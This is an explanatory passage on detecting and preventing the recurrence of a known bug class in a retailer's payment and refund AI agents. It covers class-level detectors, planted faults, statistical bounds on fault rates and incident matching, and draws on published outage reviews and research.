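All of these systems worked on conventional code, where a rule can match a function call and a crash is clear evidence of a fault. Nobody has yet measured how well agents find and repair the same misleading instruction across a company's prompts. Finding candidates is probably easier to automate than repairing them, because a false lead takes only a few minutes to check. A wrong repair to a shared template could change every agent that loads it, so the retailer should let agents propose such repairs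 but require the adapted tests and a staged release before any repair takes effect. The retailer has only three agents, so an engineer could also do the whole search by hand in an afternoon.

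## Checking that a known class of bug does not return unnoticed

Suppose the retailer finishes these repairs by October. The bug can still return the following spring if a developer has built an agent from a copy of the template saved before the fix. That copy still has the old payment tool, with its own credential and no guard, so when the agent mistakes a supplier number for an amount, it pays €7,310.42 instead of €95. The daily comparison of payments with orders misses the mistake because the script skips supplier payments, which have no customer order. When the supplier reports the overpayment, the engineer on duty files it as a new problem.

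### Why fixed bugs return

A bug can return in ways other than through a copied template. Someone may remove a guard that looks unnecessary, as Anthropic's engineers did in August 2025 with a workaround that turned out to be hiding a second bug. A new model may often make a mistake that the old one almost never made. The mechanism behind the original bug can also appear in a form that the fix doesn't cover.

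Sometimes a similar failure happens before the repairs are finished. On 18 November 2025, a change spread through the whole network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, and caused widespread errors. On 5 December, a different change also spread through the network and caused errors for about 25 minutes, affecting customers who account for about 28% of the company's web traffic. After the first outage, Cloudflare had planned measures to stop single updates from having such wide effects. The company believes these would have helped in December, but its engineers hadn't finished deploying them (Cloudflare, 2025). *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes that even known risks take time to address.

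According to a later review by Cloudflare, both outages also involved code that assumed its input would always be valid. The November program, written in Rust, called `.unwrap()`, which crashes a program if a value is missing. The December program, written in Lua, tried to read an object that didn't exist. Searching the code for `.unwrap()` after the first outage would not have found the second fault.

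Unfinished repairs are common elsewhere too. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) calls lack of follow-up the most common shortcoming in Google's thousands of incident reviews. Teams closed high-priority tasks sooner on average, but the high-priority tasks still open were almost as old as the lowest-priority ones still open.

### How often incidents repeat

How common repeat incidents seem depends on what counts as a repeat. *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022) defines a repeat as an incident with a similar symptom, cause and resolution to an earlier one, and found that repeats were about as severe as new incidents. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) scored how relevant past incidents were to each new one. In 18.8% of cases, a past incident scored above 0.8 out of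 1, and in 10.7%, none scored above 0.2. In the other 70% or so, the highest score was in between, so moving the cut-off could make repeats look rare or common.

Honeycomb's *There Are No Repeat Incidents* (2023) argues that no incident is a repeat, because people respond differently each time even when the technical failure is nearly identical. That is a good reason to investigate every incident afresh, but two incidents, such as two overpayments, can still need the same safeguard.

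*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that, over a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service, about 94% of recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days. One cause, a server running out of network ports, occurred 27 times. Many of the recurring incidents probably came from problems that nobody had fully fixed, rather than from fixed bugs coming back. A fault that returns through an old template can take much longer to reappear, so the retailer should keep checking beyond three weeks.

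These figures come from conventional cloud services, and comparable ones for deployed agents don't seem to exist yet.

### Why nobody notices

In the supplier case, the alert was too narrow. Lunney and colleagues warn against monitoring for the exact signal that would have revealed the last incident, because failures often don't recur in exactly the same way. They recommend monitoring for a class of problems, preferably through effects that users would notice.

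An alert can also stop working. Someone may mute it during a busy sale and forget to turn it back on, or a software update may rename the "amount" field, leaving the script with nothing to compare. The dashboard then looks the same as it would in a week without faults.

People may not connect a new incident to an earlier one. *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures* (2024) describes banking systems in which each team was responsible for its own part and logged incidents without fully investigating the causes. Three incidents in which storage ran out were logged as separate entries. All the engineers interviewed at a national space research center for *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) had faced the same types of problem more than once. Most blamed the lack of a structured way to learn from failures, although many also believed that ordinary good engineering practice was enough to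 prevent repeats.

### One detector for the whole class

The retailer named its bug class "unchecked quantity passed to an irreversible tool". A detector for this class should start from the actions that took effect, not from a list of agents, because nobody can list the agents that developers will build next year. For payments and invoices, it could work like this:

```
for every new entry in the payment ledger or invoice register:
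    if no trace contains the entry's ID:
        report "action without a trace"
    if there is no rule for this kind of entry:
        report "no rule"
    otherwise:
        expected = amount calculated from the order or contract
        if the actual amount differs by more than the tolerance:
            report "wrong quantity"
```

The detector covers future components because it reports "no rule" for entries it can't check. The script that missed the supplier payment skipped such entries.

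We can use the invoice agent to test whether the detector recognizes the fault in another form. In September, the agent wrote a wrong amount in 9 of 2,000 test calls. Suppose that in one of them it entered customer number 7051 as the amount, and that its tool takes amounts in euros. The table compares the new detector with a narrow one that looks only for amounts in cents equal to the order number.

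| Case | Correct amount | Actual amount | Narrow detector | Class detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle refund, order number as amount | €39.00 | €482.13 | Caught | Caught |
| Kettle invoice, customer number as amount | €43.90 | €7,051.00 | Missed | Caught |
| Kettle invoice, cents entered as euros | €43.90 | €4,390.00 | Missed | Caught |
| Supplier payment by a new agent | €95.00 | €7,310.42 | Missed | Reported as "no rule" |

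The narrow detector would catch the second case if it were extended to all identifiers, and to amounts in euros as well as cents, but it would still miss the third, which involves no identifier.

The detector has to compare the amount with the right field. Mulian and colleagues at IBM built several fixed-rule detectors, one of which matches an agent's output against its input to find values the agent has changed, cut short or invented. A check like this would accept 48213 if it searched the whole input, as the retailer's checking agent did.

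The detector should also calculate the expected amount independently of the guard, for example from the accounting system's records. If both used the same faulty calculation, the guard would let a wrong payment through and the detector would miss it. Even then, the detector can't find an error in the order record, or a wrong quantity in a system it doesn't read. If the retailer gives an agent a tool for ordering stock, it has to add the warehouse's records to those the detector reads.

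A working guard should keep wrong payments out of the ledger, so the retailer should also count the payments the guard refuses. If refusals rise from 2 to 40 a week after a model update, the old mistake has returned, even though no customer has received a wrong amount.

### Making new components inherit the protection

Developers in a hurry will copy whatever already works, so the protected version has to be the easiest to use. The retailer's shared guard already blocks any tool that hasn't registered a way to calculate the expected amount. The supplier agent bypassed the guard because its old credential still worked. If the retailer cancels every payment credential except the guard's, an agent built from an old template can't pay anyone, and its developer finds out on the first test.

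New tools can inherit the regression test in a similar way. Instead of writing one test per agent, developers write a test that goes through the list of registered tools, sends an absurd amount to a copy of each and expects a refusal. A tool added next year is then tested without anyone having to remember it. (A tool that isn't registered can't pay, so it can't avoid the test either.)

Cloudflare took this approach after its outages by building Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors them for problems and reverses bad ones automatically. Teams could do this before, but each had to do considerable work to set it up, so not all of them did. Now, when engineers identify a risky kind of configuration, they bring it into Snapstone, which applies these protections by default.

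### Planting faults to test the detector

The only direct way to know that a detector works is to give it a fault and see whether someone receives an alert. The retailer can do this as follows:

1. Write faulty cases in several forms, including some that have never occurred.
2. Create a matching test order, trace and ledger entry for each case, in an account that can't pay real people. The entries have to bypass the guard, or they will never reach the detector.
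3. Send them through the same data path as live entries, at random times that include nights and weekends. Only one person should know the schedule.
4. Record when each fault entered, when the detector reported it and when a person opened the alert.
5. Remove the test entries from the accounts and statistics.

Suppose the retailer plants 20 faults over four weeks and gets these results:

| Planted fault | Planted | Caught |
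|---|---|---|
| Identifier used as a refund amount | 5 | 5 |
| Invoice in the wrong unit | 5 | 5 |
| Payout without the commission deducted | 5 | 5 |
| Delivery charge refunded twice | 5 | 1 |

The detector caught 80% overall, but that average is misleading because, with a tolerance of €5, it misses a second refund of the usual €4.90 delivery charge. The one duplicate delivery refund it caught was for a more expensive delivery. The retailer could lower the tolerance to one cent and write exceptions for legitimate differences.

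Detection and response times matter as much as the share of faults caught. If the detector runs once a day, it finds a fault after 12 hours on average, but an alert on Friday night may wait until Monday. At the original rate of 40 a week, the refund agent would make about 14 more overpayments in those two and a half days. A measurement that stopped at the detector's report would leave out most of the delay.

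A monthly batch of planted faults shows which forms of the bug the detector misses, but the detector could stop working the day after. Planting a single fault every day takes little effort and checks that the whole chain still works, including a person's response.

Planted faults should resemble real ones, or the detector will catch a larger share of them than it would of real faults. *CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that realistic faults can be planted in agent traces. A model inserted a mistake into each successful run, based on a similar failed run that people had labeled. Four experts then tried to tell these runs from real failures. They judged 47.1% of the artificial failures to be real and recognized only 42.3% of the real ones, which is no better than guessing. But even realistic faults can be planted in unrealistic proportions. For example, a batch made up mostly of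 kettle refunds would make this detector look better than it is.

### What a week without alarms shows

If a fault occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a week of 20,000 refund runs has no faults, the fault rate is therefore below 0.015%, with 95% confidence. This rules out the original rate of 0.2%, but not a rate of up to three faults a week.

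The calculation assumes that the detector checks every run and catches every fault. If it catches only a share s of them, the chance that a run produces an alarm is s × p instead of p, and the bound becomes

p < 3 / (s × n)

| One clean week of refunds | Upper bound on the fault rate | Faults a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs checked, every fault caught | 0.015% | 3 |
| All runs checked, 80% of faults caught | 0.019% | about 4 |
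| All runs checked, 60% of faults caught | 0.025% | 5 |
| Random 5% of runs checked, every fault caught | 0.3% | 60 |
| Detector not working | None | Unknown |

The table includes a 60% row because the share of faults caught is itself an estimate. A detector that really catches 60% of faults would still catch 16 or more out of 20 about 5% of the time, so the retailer should use the more cautious figure until it has planted more faults. The 5% sample is much less useful because it can't rule out even the original fault rate.

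The correction for missed faults works only if real faults come in roughly the same forms as the planted ones. The example detector misses almost all double refunds of the delivery charge, so a week without alarms is little evidence that this fault did not occur.

The retailer also needs a separate bound for each agent. A new agent with 300 runs and no faults could still have a fault rate of 1%, which a total dominated by refunds would hide. Four clean weeks together would lower the refund bound to about 0.004%, but only if the agent stays the same. *It's Never the Thing That Broke*, Vanessa Huerta Granda's 2026 talk at QCon San Francisco, says in its abstract that models, prompts and tools may have changed by the time a team has acted on an incident. After such a change, the count for that agent has to restart from zero.

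### Matching new incidents with old records

When someone opens an incident record, software can search past records for similar cases. *TSG Suggester* (2026), which recommends troubleshooting guides, is based on the observation that many incidents have happened before and already have a correct procedure. The search should include other teams' records. *RETRACE* (2026) examined 565 repairs of failed software builds from 101 code repositories and found related repairs across repositories as well as within them.

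Matching failures by symptom alone would miss some matches and suggest false ones. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares agent failures by cause, trigger, correction, task stage and a short summary. Software turns this text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close two failures are. It accepts very close pairs, rejects distant ones and sends the nearest of the uncertain pairs to a language model. The model then writes a description of each group of matched failures, which must fit every failure in the group and exclude similar ones outside it.

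Huang and colleagues applied this to 1,244 failures and obtained 536 descriptions. Human reviewers of a sample accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. Because about one wrong match in six looked right to them, the retailer should have the software suggest a few old records and let an engineer choose. The engineer should search again once the cause is known.

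ProbeAgent also checks whether a failure recurs in a different setting. It creates at least three new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format. If the same error appears in at least two thirds of them, the method attributes it to the agent's general behavior. If it appears in none, the method attributes it to the original task. The check works better for frequent failures than for rare ones. The refund fault appeared in 5.9% of calls even on the inputs most prone to it. At that rate, three attempts at each of three tasks would have a 58% chance of missing it, in which case the method would wrongly classify it as specific to refunds.

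#### Reusing past diagnoses

Two research systems, ErrorProbe and CORRECT, use old diagnoses to find the faulty step in a new failed run. According to a November 2026 survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues, ErrorProbe stores individual cases, while CORRECT condenses recurring failures into general patterns.

CORRECT describes each failure pattern by its typical signs, the conditions that led to it and advice on spotting it. For a new failure, it retrieves the closest patterns and adds them to the model's prompt. On the Who&When collection, this raised GPT-5's accuracy in naming the exact step where a run went wrong from 8.6% to 17.2% on Magentic-One runs, and from 18.3% to 38.1% on runs by automatically generated agent teams. That is about 5 more runs out of 58 and 25 more out of 126. The cost of diagnosing the Magentic-One runs rose from $0.86 to $0.89.

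Giving the model complete old traces worked much less well. With a small Qwen model, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 5.2% on Magentic-One runs and fell from 19.1% to 15.9% on the others. Old traces are long and full of irrelevant details, which is another reason to write short incident records.

Yu and colleagues also report that more than 80% of the failed runs closely resembled at least one other. This probably overstates how often the same mistake recurred, because the runs came from only two systems and would share much of their wording anyway. Part of CORRECT's benefit may come from general advice rather than a good match. When Yu and colleagues replaced all the retrieved patterns with unrelated ones, GPT-5's accuracy on Magentic-One runs fell to 12.1%, still above the 8.6% it reached without any patterns.

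*Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ErrorProbe, which saves diagnoses more selectively. One agent proposes explanations, a second looks for evidence by running code or checking conditions, and a third decides. The system saves a diagnosis only if the second agent has reproduced the error and the third is sufficiently confident. This keeps plausible but wrong diagnoses from influencing later ones.

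Across three benchmarks, the memory raised average accuracy on the faulty step from 26% to 31% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 29% to 35% with Qwen3 32B. The gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was smaller. In a separate test on four types of task, accuracy rose most on school mathematics problems, from 30% to 65%, and least on simple programming tasks, from 33% to 37%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how often errors repeat within each type. The mathematics scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a test set of about 20 runs, so the size of that gain is very uncertain.

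Neither system would reliably recognize the refund fault. ErrorProbe works backward from a visible anomaly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that silent failures remain difficult. ErrorProbe's rule about reproducing errors could also keep the fault out of its memory, because a single re-run would usually produce the right amount. Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that similarity to past failures only makes a diagnosis plausible, while a controlled re-run tests it. In the supplier case, the old record would give the engineer a good first idea, which they could test in a minute by sending an absurd amount to a copy of the payment tool.

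### Counting recurrences

*Unsafe and Unused?* (2026), a study of security in open-source projects, offers a measure called type recidivism:

type recidivism = fixes for a type of weakness that the project had fixed before / all fixes in the period

It counts vulnerabilities over 30 days. The retailer has far fewer incidents, so a quarter would be a more practical period. If it fixes 12 incidents in a quarter and three belong to classes it had already fixed, the rate is 25%.

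The recurrence rate depends heavily on how broad the classes are. With a class as broad as "wrong tool argument", almost every incident would be a recurrence. The rate also tends to rise over time as the list of fixed classes grows, and it rises when engineers get better at matching incidents to those classes. The individual cases are therefore more useful than the trend. For each case, the team should ask which protection was supposed to stop it and whether that protection was missing, switched off or too narrow.

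### Instructions or code

The retailer could give its agents records of their own past incidents, with an instruction such as "Never use an identifier as an amount". This takes minutes and can cover cases that no fixed rule describes. But the results for CORRECT and ErrorProbe come from models that diagnose failures, so they don't show that a refund agent would make fewer mistakes after reading its records.

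Even a good instruction only makes a mistake less likely. If it prevented 90% of the wrong refunds, four a week would still go out at the original rate, while a working guard would stop them all. An instruction can also lose its effect when the model changes, and every added record takes up space in the prompt.

Anthropic used both approaches after the problems with its coding agent in spring 2026. It added guidance to CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that the agent reads, to ensure that changes intended for one model apply only to that model. For prompt changes in general, it relied on a required set of evaluations.

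Cloudflare's engineers turn lessons from incidents into short rules, and AI reviewers check all code against them. If they find a possible violation, a person also reviews the code. The company says these rules would have stopped both outages before release. This is easy to believe for the ban on `.unwrap()`, which a text search can enforce. It is less certain for the rule that services must check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state, because a reviewer has to judge what "expected" means and may miss a violation.

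The retailer should guard against this class of refund bug with a check in code, because comparing two amounts requires no judgment. Instructions to the model are more useful where no simple comparison exists. Each instruction should link to the incident that prompted it and have its own test, so that developers can see whether a new model still needs it.
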